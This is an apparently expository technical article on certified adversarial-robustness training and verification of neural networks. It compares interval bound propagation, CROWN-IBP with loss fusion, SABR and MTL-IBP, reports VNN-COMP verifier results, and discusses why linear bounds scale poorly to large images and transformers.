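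Xu and colleagues say training efficiency improved by two orders of magnitude, but the measured speedups are 44-fold and 47-fold. Their training runs on Tiny-ImageNet used batches of 110 or 120 images, so the fixed-batch table is a better guide to the resources those runs needed.

### Verified errors

Xu and colleagues trained each network with IBP and with loss fusion, using the same settings. The table gives verified errors at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet.

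| Network | CIFAR-10, IBP | CIFAR-10, loss fusion | Tiny-ImageNet, IBP | Tiny-ImageNet, loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 69.56% | 66.62% | 87.96% | 87.31% |
| DenseNet | 69.59% | 67.57% | 86.87% | 85.44% |
| WideResNet | 70.04% | 67.77% | 85.15% | 84.14% |
| ResNeXt | 70.41% | 68.25% | 87.70% | 86.95% |

Loss fusion lowered the verified error by 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.7 to 1.4 points on Tiny-ImageNet. It also lowered the error on unmodified images, for example from 57.95% to 53.71% for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10.

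On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with all 1,000 classes, a WideResNet trained with loss fusion had a verified error of 91.27% at ε = 1/255, compared with 93.87% for an earlier IBP network. This comparison is less controlled because Gowal and colleagues trained the IBP network separately.

The last phase of training and the final evaluation both used IBP alone, so the linear bounds improved these results only through their effect on the trained weights. This leaves open whether a tighter method could prove more about the finished networks.

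### Tighter bounds on an interval-trained network

Lyu and colleagues tested this on DM-large, trained with IBP on CIFAR-10. They applied each linear method twice, first with CROWN's default slopes, which follow the area rule, and then with their own tight strategy. The table gives the verified error at ε = 8/255 and the average lower bound on the margins.

| Method | Error, default slopes | Margin bound, default slopes | Error, tight strategy | Margin bound, tight strategy |
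|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 70.10% | 2.125 | 70.10% | 2.125 |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | −12.0 | 70.01% | 2.152 |
| LBP (forward mode) | 100% | −245,860 | 70.05% | 2.128 |
| CROWN-LBP | 99.99% | −151,630 | 69.98% | 2.152 |

The best linear method lowered the verified error by 0.12 percentage points, or 12 images in every 10,000.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the many dead neurons, whose inputs are never positive in the region. A dead neuron always outputs zero, which both IBP and linear bounds represent exactly, so linear bounds can be tighter only at neurons whose output varies with the input. More than 95% of the neurons in a normally trained network were unstable, but most neurons in the IBP-trained network were dead. IBP training tends to produce dead neurons because they pass on no change in the input.

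Later measurements confirm that few neurons remain unstable. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) studied a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at ε = 2/255. Sampling distorted inputs showed that at least 0.97% of its neurons were unstable, and IBP bounds showed that at most 1.26% were.

Even a few unstable neurons can make the bounds very loose if the slopes suit the network poorly. As in the worked example, the area rule can put a neuron's lower line below zero. This error widens the ranges in the next layer, so more neurons look unstable and the error grows again. LBP uses these widened ranges throughout the network, so its margin bound is far worse than that of CROWN-IBP, which takes the hidden neurons' ranges from IBP. IBP training has also tuned the weights for constant bounds, which the default slopes don't match.

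Tighter bounds can help more when neurons with negative inputs don't simply output zero. Lyu and colleagues also used IBP to train a network with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. A neuron with a negative input range therefore still passes on a small signal, and linear bounds can track how such signals cancel. At ε = 2/255, CROWN-LBP reduced the network's verified error from 52.02% to 47.26%. At ε = 8/255, the reduction was only 0.6 percentage points.

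Lyu and colleagues also designed an activation function called ParamRamp, which is flat or nearly flat on both sides, so a neuron can block changes in the input without outputting zero. With this function, a WideResNet reached a verified error of 82.94% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 84.14% for the loss-fusion network of Xu and colleagues. On MNIST, ParamRamp made CROWN-IBP training take 51% longer.

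### Better interval training

In 2021, changes to IBP training itself removed much of the advantage of linear bounds. Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, found that IBP needed long schedules partly because the intervals are extremely wide at the start. With n inputs per neuron, a layer of random weights W multiplies the average interval width by

(n/2) × E|W|,

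where E|W| is the average absolute weight and the factor ½ accounts for the ReLU. Under Xavier initialization, a standard way to choose the starting weights, this product is √n/4. A layer with 32,768 inputs therefore makes the intervals 45 times as wide. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

They also added batch normalization after every layer, and two penalties that apply while ε rises. One keeps the intervals from widening, and the other keeps too many neurons from dying. The next table compares the verified errors of this improved method, ordinary IBP and loss fusion on CNN-7, at the same ε as before. All three used the same networks, including the added batch normalization.

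| Dataset and schedule | IBP | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | Improved IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 70 epochs | 69.88% | 71.29% | 68.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 160 epochs | 67.01% | 69.67% | 65.58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 80 epochs, ε rising for 10 | 82.92% | 82.81% | 82.45% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 80 epochs, ε rising for 20 | 82.84% | 83.35% | 82.36% |

On these short schedules, loss fusion did worse than ordinary IBP in three of the four cases. Shi and colleagues found that loss fusion usually needs more epochs to give good results. One possible reason is that the fused bound stays loose while the IBP ranges of the margins are wide, but the experiments don't test this.

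Batch normalization alone improved verified error by an amount similar to the gain from linear bounds. Earlier versions of CNN-7 had no normalization after the hidden fully connected layer. Adding it reduced the verified error of ordinary IBP from 69.21% to 67.01% on the 160-epoch schedule. Loss fusion had reduced verified error from 69.56% to 66.62% in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, which used a 2,000-epoch schedule.

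While ε was rising, a CIFAR-10 epoch on one RTX 2080 Ti took 55 seconds with IBP, 64 with the improved method and 79 with loss fusion. The 160-epoch runs took 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0 hours. The improved method's best run reached a verified error of 65.03% using about a twentieth of the total GPU time that Xu and colleagues needed to reach 66.62%.

### Mixing intervals with attacks

Certified training has since moved towards methods that combine IBP with adversarial attacks. Two widely used examples are SABR and MTL-IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) puts IBP "at the core of *all* recent state-of-the-art certified training methods".

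SABR first runs an attack to find a damaging input, then applies IBP only to a small box around it. In the tuned settings of Mao and colleagues, the box's radius is 10% of the full radius for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 70% at ε = 8/255. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss on an attacked image and the IBP loss over the whole region, with a weight on the IBP loss of 1% at ε = 2/255 and 50% at ε = 8/255.

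Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst case, so a low training loss doesn't prove anything about it. A separate verifier provides the proof by bounding the network after training.

Mao and colleagues estimate the time for one training batch as follows, where T is the time for an ordinary batch, including gradients, and M is the number of attack steps:

- IBP: 2T
- CROWN-IBP with loss fusion: 4T
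- SABR and MTL-IBP: (M + 2)T

With two attack steps, the mixed methods therefore take about as long as loss fusion.

Mao and colleagues tuned all these methods on a version of CNN-7 with batch normalization. Their CROWN-IBP always includes loss fusion, because the original version can't scale to Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives the verified error and the training time on a single GPU. The CIFAR-10 runs at ε = 8/255 used an RTX 2080 Ti and the others used an NVIDIA L4, so times are comparable only within a column.

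| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 44.01%, 3.3 h | 64.72%, 3.1 h | 80.18%, 19 h |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 42.89%, 7.5 h | 67.41%, 5.8 h | 77.86%, 56 h |
| SABR | 36.39%, 6.7 h | 64.66%, 11 h | 79.04%, 31 h |
| MTL-IBP | 35.59%, 10 h | 64.59%, 6.1 h | 72.27%, 42 h |

Loss fusion took 1.9 to 3 times as long as IBP over the whole run, a larger overhead than in the earlier studies. One likely reason is that these runs used linear bounds for more of the schedule. On Tiny-ImageNet, loss fusion's verified error was 2.3 points lower than IBP's, but MTL-IBP did much better in less time. At ε = 8/255, loss fusion did worse than IBP.

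These errors are lower than those in the earlier tables partly because Mao and colleagues used a stronger verifier. They tried IBP first, then CROWN-IBP, and finally MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound program that could run for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

Linear relaxations remain important at this stage. The next table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each verifier could prove robust at ε = 2/255.

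| Training method | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

For the IBP-trained network, linear bounds again added almost nothing. For the network trained with MTL-IBP, IBP could verify almost no images, but CROWN-IBP verified 23% and branch-and-bound 64%. Much of the computation has therefore moved from training to verification, which has to run only once for each test image.

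Tighter bounds can make the training loss harder to minimize, even when they bring it closer to the true worst case. Mao and colleagues point to earlier studies in which more precise relaxations produced a loss that was less smooth and more sensitive to small changes in the weights.

### Loss fusion in 2026

Researchers now use loss fusion mainly as part of the CROWN-IBP baseline. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reran the main methods with 300 tuning trials per benchmark. On CIFAR-10, they turned loss fusion off because CROWN-IBP generally performed better without it. With only ten classes, it was practical to bound each margin separately.

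SABR and MTL-IBP provided all of the best available combinations of ordinary and verified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, MTL-IBP improved both kinds of accuracy by about two percentage points over earlier work.

At ε = 8/255, all four methods contributed to the best combinations and differed only modestly. IBP and CROWN-IBP gave the strongest guarantees among the networks with higher ordinary accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this larger ε has stalled.

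Their tuning also shows that linear bounds help more at the smaller ε. For CROWN-IBP at ε = 8/255, the best settings reduced the weight on the linear bound almost to zero by the end of the ramp-up, while at ε = 2/255 a higher final weight worked better. The original CROWN-IBP experiments likewise kept linear bounds throughout training only at the smaller ε.

The main comparison, like most work in this field, used settings tuned on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images from the CIFAR-10 training set, every method did worse. The published errors are therefore somewhat too low.

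The verification needed for such comparisons can take longer than the training. At ε = 2/255, verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks took 1,311 hours in total, and verifying the SABR networks took 1,585. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut these totals to 208 and 227 hours without changing which networks performed best.

CROWN-IBP is also still used outside research on certified training. In November 2026, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* used auto_LiRPA to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with CROWN-IBP for 200 epochs. The loss uses verified margins between pairs of classes, which suggests that the training did not use loss fusion.

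## What still keeps linear bounds off large inputs?

With loss fusion, the time and memory needed for training no longer grow with the number of classes, but the backward pass still takes the ranges of the hidden neurons from IBP. Those ranges can widen with every layer, and narrowing them with backward passes uses most of the time and memory that CROWN-IBP saved. Every step also takes more time and memory on larger images, and transformers add operations that straight lines bound poorly.

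### Interval widths multiply

IBP multiplies the radii of a layer's input intervals by |W|. In a network without ReLUs, the radii after m layers are therefore

|W⁽ᵐ⁾| ⋯ |W⁽²⁾| |W⁽¹⁾| r,

while the true radii are

|W⁽ᵐ⁾ ⋯ W⁽²⁾ W⁽¹⁾| r.

The true radii are computed by multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative paths can cancel. IBP takes absolute values at every layer, which prevents any cancellation, and the gap between its radii and the true ones can grow geometrically with depth.

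A layer that turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 returns the original values when applied twice, so a stack of any even number of these layers returns its input unchanged. If each input has radius ε, each output of the stack also has radius ε. But each row of |W| sums to √2, so IBP multiplies the radius by √2 at every layer and gives a radius of 32ε after ten layers and 1,024ε after twenty.

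Wider layers can make this much worse. For a layer of n neurons, the same kind of matrix has entries of ±1/√n, and IBP multiplies the radius by √n at each layer. With 1,024 neurons per layer, the radius reaches 1,024ε after only two layers.

ReLUs slow the growth by cutting off the negative part of each interval, but they don't stop it. For randomly initialized ReLU networks, Shi and colleagues give a growth factor of √n/4 per layer, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has n = 576, which gives a factor of 6, so ten such layers would widen the intervals about 60 million times. Image size doesn't affect this factor, because a convolutional neuron has the same number of inputs at any resolution. Large images widen the intervals only indirectly, since their classifiers usually have more layers and channels.

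A final backward pass can't make up for wide IBP ranges, because it uses lines computed from those ranges, and wider ranges give looser lines. Suppose a neuron's true range is [0.4, 0.6] and IBP returns a range 32 times as wide, [−2.7, 3.7]. The neuron is stable, but the program treats it as unstable because the IBP range includes zero. At the centre of the true range, the neuron outputs 0.5, while its upper line gives 1.85.

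IBP-based training adjusts the weights to prevent most of this growth, but it lowers accuracy. Without such training, CROWN-IBP, which combines IBP with one backward pass, can fail completely. On the ResNet18 that Müller and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, CROWN-IBP verified no images, while using backward bounds for the hidden layers verified 648.

### The price of tighter hidden bounds

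Computing backward bounds for the hidden neurons brings back the factor N, and on that ResNet18 it took a median of 397 seconds per image. VGG-16 has 13.6 million neurons at ImageNet size. If 1% of them are unstable and the program bounds only those, one image takes about as much arithmetic as 136,000 ordinary passes, whereas loss fusion needs only a single row.

Verifiers face the same problem when they split a property into subproblems. Each split narrows the ranges of other neurons, so recomputing the hidden bounds would tighten them. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) reports that this can take 10 seconds per subproblem on a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. A search may visit millions of subproblems, so existing verifiers compute the hidden bounds once, at the start, and afterwards improve only the bounds on the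 output.

### Certifying one class at a time

After training, the number of classes again affects memory and time, because a proof of robustness needs a positive lower bound on every margin. A program that runs IBP first needs rows in the backward pass only for the classes that IBP can't rule out.

For networks trained purely with IBP, few images benefit from these rows, so the number of classes hardly matters. It matters more for networks trained with MTL-IBP at small ε, where IBP alone verifies almost nothing.

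In the worst case, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes 999 rows per image, or about 50 million rows in total. A program has to compute these rows only once, and it can process them in small groups to save memory. When the first bounds fail, the search that follows can take far longer than computing these rows.

Ladner and colleagues report how long this search can take for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. For each network, the verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. The wide versions have more neurons per layer.

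| Dataset and ε | Network | Correctly classified | Verified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

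The 2,994 timeouts alone used about 830 hours. They also make it impossible to tell which network is more robust at ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where the true share of robust images is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network classifies more images correctly but is harder to verify.

These images are only 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, and the networks were small enough for the verifier to run on all of them. The timeouts come from bounds that stay too loose after many splits.

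### From 56 × 56 to 224 × 224

Xu and colleagues reduced the ImageNet images to 64 × 64 pixels and trained on 56 × 56 crops, which have 9,408 input values each. A standard 224 × 224 crop has 150,528, or 16 times as many.

With loss fusion, this increase is large but manageable. A convolutional network applies its filters at 16 times as many positions, so an ordinary pass takes 16 times as much work. The single row of coefficients grows by the same factor. The WideResNet used 39.1 GB for a batch of 100 Tiny-ImageNet images, so the same number of full-size crops would need about 630 GB, which would barely fit on eight 80 GB GPUs.

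Time scales similarly. An epoch on the 100,000 images of Tiny-ImageNet took 636 seconds on four GTX 1080 Ti GPUs. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so an epoch on full-size images would take roughly 36 hours on the same hardware, and much less on current GPUs. Both estimates assume that the network keeps the same layers and filters, although a good ImageNet classifier would normally be larger.

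The low-resolution results are less encouraging, since the verified error on the reduced ImageNet images was above 91%. Enough GPUs could make the same training possible at 224 × 224, but they wouldn't tighten the hidden-layer bounds.

### Proofs on full-size photographs

Verifiers have already proved properties of a full-size ImageNet classifier. VNN-COMP includes a benchmark with VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and takes 224 × 224 images. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists it in the extended track, which is for benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams voted to include. The benchmark moved to the regular track in 2026.

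That year α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties on an NVIDIA A10G with 24 GB of memory. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers wrote with Claude Code in two months, proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. All four used the same type of machine, and the time limits averaged 20 minutes per property.

The properties range from changes to a single input value to changes to all 150,528. The benchmark's description doesn't give the size of the changes or how many of the 18 properties are at each end of that range. The competition report doesn't specify which bounds α,β-CROWN used for the hidden layers. The program combines several methods, and its developers choose settings for each benchmark.

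The difficulty depends heavily on how many input values can change. If only one can change, it affects at most 3 × 3 positions in the first layer, or 576 of its 3.2 million neurons, and the rest stay constant. In forward mode, the layer's coefficient matrix then takes 13 MB, compared with 1.9 TB if every value can change. Without the pixel counts, 18 proofs out of 18 don't show that the verifier can handle the usual ℓ∞ ball at this resolution.

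The next table compares α,β-CROWN's results on five image benchmarks from 2026.

| Benchmark | Input values | Properties | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, Tiny-ImageNet | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
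| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The number of inputs doesn't determine how many properties the verifier leaves undecided. It left the most undecided on the smallest images and none on the largest. But the benchmarks aren't equally demanding. For the first three, each benchmark's organizers removed images that plain CROWN could easily verify, and the verifier had only 100 seconds per image.

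The Collins Aerospace benchmark has by far the largest inputs, but no program proved any of its properties true. Every solved property was false, which a program can show by finding one counterexample, without computing any bounds.

### Products of two uncertain quantities

Transformers are difficult to bound even when the network and the image are small. Their attention layers compute a score for each pair of input positions, which determines how strongly one position influences the other. The score is the dot product of one position's query vector and the other's key vector, both computed from the input.

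A linear layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, which linear bounds represent exactly. In attention, both factors are uncertain, and the product xy is not a linear function of x and y. If x lies in [lₓ, uₓ] and y in [l_y, u_y], one valid pair of linear bounds is

l_y x + lₓ y − lₓ l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + lₓ y − lₓ u_y.

The lower bound holds because x − lₓ and y − l_y are never negative, so their product isn't either. The upper bound follows in the same way from x − lₓ and u_y − y.

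For x in [1, 3] and y in [2, 4], the product xy has the linear lower bound 2x + y − 2, which is exact at x = 1, y = 2. At x = 3, y = 4, the bound is 8 but the product is 12. This error of 4 is the largest over these ranges, and it equals the product of their widths. Doubling both widths therefore quadruples the largest error, while doubling the input range of an unstable ReLU only doubles the gap between its bounding lines. A score with 64 products can accumulate 64 such errors.

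The scores then go through a softmax, which takes their exponentials and divides each by the sum. The layer multiplies these weights by a third set of uncertain vectors, the values. Bounding the layer therefore requires linear bounds for the exponentials, the division and this second set of products. All of these operations are curved, so there are no stable neurons to skip.

### Sequence length

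The number of attention scores grows with the square of the sequence length. With S positions and h attention heads, which are sets of scores computed side by side, a layer has hS² scores. A layer in the smallest GPT-2 model has 12 heads and 768 values per position. On a text of 512 positions, a layer of this size has 3.1 million scores, and computing them takes 201 million multiplications. Weighting the value vectors takes another 201 million.

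The program needs a range for each score before it can choose lines to bound the score's exponential. Computing these ranges with a backward pass takes a coefficient matrix with one row per score and one column per value in the previous layer's output. That output has 512 × 768 = 393,216 values, so a dense matrix would take 4.9 TB for the lower or upper bounds alone. Doubling the text length gives four times as many rows and twice as many columns, which makes the matrix eight times as large.

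The rows start out sparse because each score involves only two positions. But after passing through one earlier attention layer, they can depend on every position, much as a fully connected layer removes the zeros from convolutional rows. The final pass from a single output still takes little memory and time. The ranges of the intermediate quantities take most of the memory, as in convolutional networks.

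### How far transformer proofs reach

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP show how small a network has to be for linear bounds to work reasonably well. They have two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters, while VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters. They divide a CIFAR-10 image into only 4 or 16 patches, whereas a common vision transformer divides a 224 × 224 image into 196. They also use batch normalization instead of the usual layer normalization, which divides by an uncertain quantity.

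At ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. ACT reported proofs for all 200, but some may be false. The benchmark contains almost no images with known adversarial examples, so it can't reveal false proofs, and ACT received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks.

Larger language models have so far required weaker guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks next-token predictions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with a method based on derivatives. The method multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor, which the researchers chose by testing. With a factor of 2, sampling and attacks found no false certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a small BERT model. No theorem guarantees that the factor is large enough, so these certificates are not proofs in the sense of linear bound propagation.

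### Clip-and-Verify

Some recent methods tighten hidden bounds without a full backward pass. Clip-and-Verify does this during branch-and-bound by reusing linear functions that the verifier has already computed.

When a subproblem assumes that a neuron's input is negative, the neuron's stored lower function must also be negative. This gives a linear constraint on the network's input and rules out part of the region. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and the constraint is x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ can be at most 0, and the same holds for x₂. The box that bounds the region shrinks to a quarter of its original size.

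The program then concretizes the stored functions of the other hidden neurons again. If a neuron's upper function is x₁ + 2x₂, its upper bound falls from 3 to 0. Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. Their more precise version, complete clipping, also keeps the constraint. Under that constraint, the function's largest value is −1, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0, so the neuron is always negative in this subproblem.

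For each constraint, relaxed clipping takes time proportional to the number of inputs. Complete clipping with one constraint reduces to choosing a single number, which the program finds by sorting. On the network where computing new hidden bounds took 10 seconds per subproblem, concretizing the stored functions took 0.3 seconds.

The method therefore reduces the computation needed to update bounds, but only after they have been computed in full once. It also has to store the linear functions of the unstable neurons. For a 224 × 224 image, one function has 150,528 coefficients and takes 0.6 MB. With 100,000 unstable neurons, the lower functions alone would take 60 GB, compared with 1.2 GB for a CIFAR-10 image.

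The largest gains came on problems with few inputs. On a benchmark for control systems, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million and the total time from 115 to 84 seconds. On the nn4sys benchmark, it halved the number of subproblems but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, because each subproblem took longer.

The improvement was smaller on images. Adding clipping to BICCOS, a strong branch-and-bound method, raised the number of properties proved from 121 to 131 out of 200 on CIFAR-100 and from 138 to 144 out of 200 on Tiny-ImageNet. Attacks showed that at most 168 and 157 of these properties, respectively, could be true. For a vision transformer, the share of properties proved rose from 59% to 61%, and the average time per proof fell from 22 to 11 seconds.

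### Affine-image propagation

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) makes the opposite trade and uses more computation for each bound. It studies attacks in which the Euclidean length of the total change is limited, so the region is a ball instead of a box. CROWN still chooses the lines for each ReLU from separate intervals, which amounts to enclosing the ball in a box. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

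An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, replaced the box with an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. This works poorly when a layer stretches the region at an angle to those axes. For example, if two neurons compute nearly the same function, their joint values form a thin ellipse along the diagonal. An axis-aligned ellipsoid that covers this ellipse also contains many points where the two neurons differ.

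The new method keeps the slanted shape by describing it as the image of the previous layer's region under the weight matrix, then optimizes the linear bounds over this smaller set. Solving this exactly would require semidefinite programming, which becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons, so the method checks a simpler condition that is sufficient for a valid bound.

The table gives results for CNN-A-Adv, a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, at a radius of 32/255. Attacks showed that at most 63.5% of the images could be robust.

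| Method | Verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 0.5% | 2.5 s |
| SDP-CROWN | 9% | 8.0 s |
| Affine-image method | 39.5% | 24.6 s |
| β-CROWN (branch-and-bound) | 12.5% | 122 s |
| Affine-image method with branch-and-bound | 49% | 49 s |

The affine-image method takes about ten times as long as α-CROWN to compute one set of bounds, but it proves far more than branch-and-bound with the usual relaxation, and in less time. On some networks trained to limit how much their outputs change when their inputs change, it was faster than α-CROWN.

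Chiu and colleagues tested only MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On the networks without such a limit, they applied the new constraint only to the first layer. That layer would remain manageable for larger images. The condition requires a matrix of interactions between nearby inputs, which would take about 45 MB for a 3 × 3 convolution on a 224 × 224 photograph, but about 21 GB between two 64-channel layers at the same resolution. The method can also handle the more common ℓ∞ region, but the main experiments don't show how much it helps there.

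### Memory or looseness?

Memory may not be the main barrier, even though some programs stop before producing any bound, because a program can usually use less memory by processing fewer rows at once, which takes longer. On an 80 GB GPU, auto_LiRPA probably ran out of memory on ResNet34, and splitting the weights across two GPUs reduced memory use by at most 39%. But Scepter computed full DeepPoly bounds for VGG-16 on a single GPU in 909 seconds.

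Fifteen minutes may be acceptable for verifying one photograph, but it is too slow for training. At that speed, one pass through ImageNet would take about 37 years on one GPU, even without computing gradients. Training therefore has to use hidden bounds that are faster to compute, however much memory is available.

The evidence that loose bounds are the obstacle is stronger, because they limit verification even when memory is plentiful. α-CROWN bounds the small network CNN-A-Adv in seconds but verifies almost nothing at the radius in the table. α,β-CROWN fits the small vision transformers on a 24 GB GPU but leaves more than a third of their properties undecided. A larger GPU could process more subproblems at a time, but the number of subproblems can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

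Loose bounds are therefore the main obstacle to useful proofs, and the known ways to tighten them take too much computation for large inputs. Memory matters most for large convolutional networks with ordinary or adversarial training, when the distortions are very small. In these cases, full backward bounds are often tight enough but hard to compute at all.
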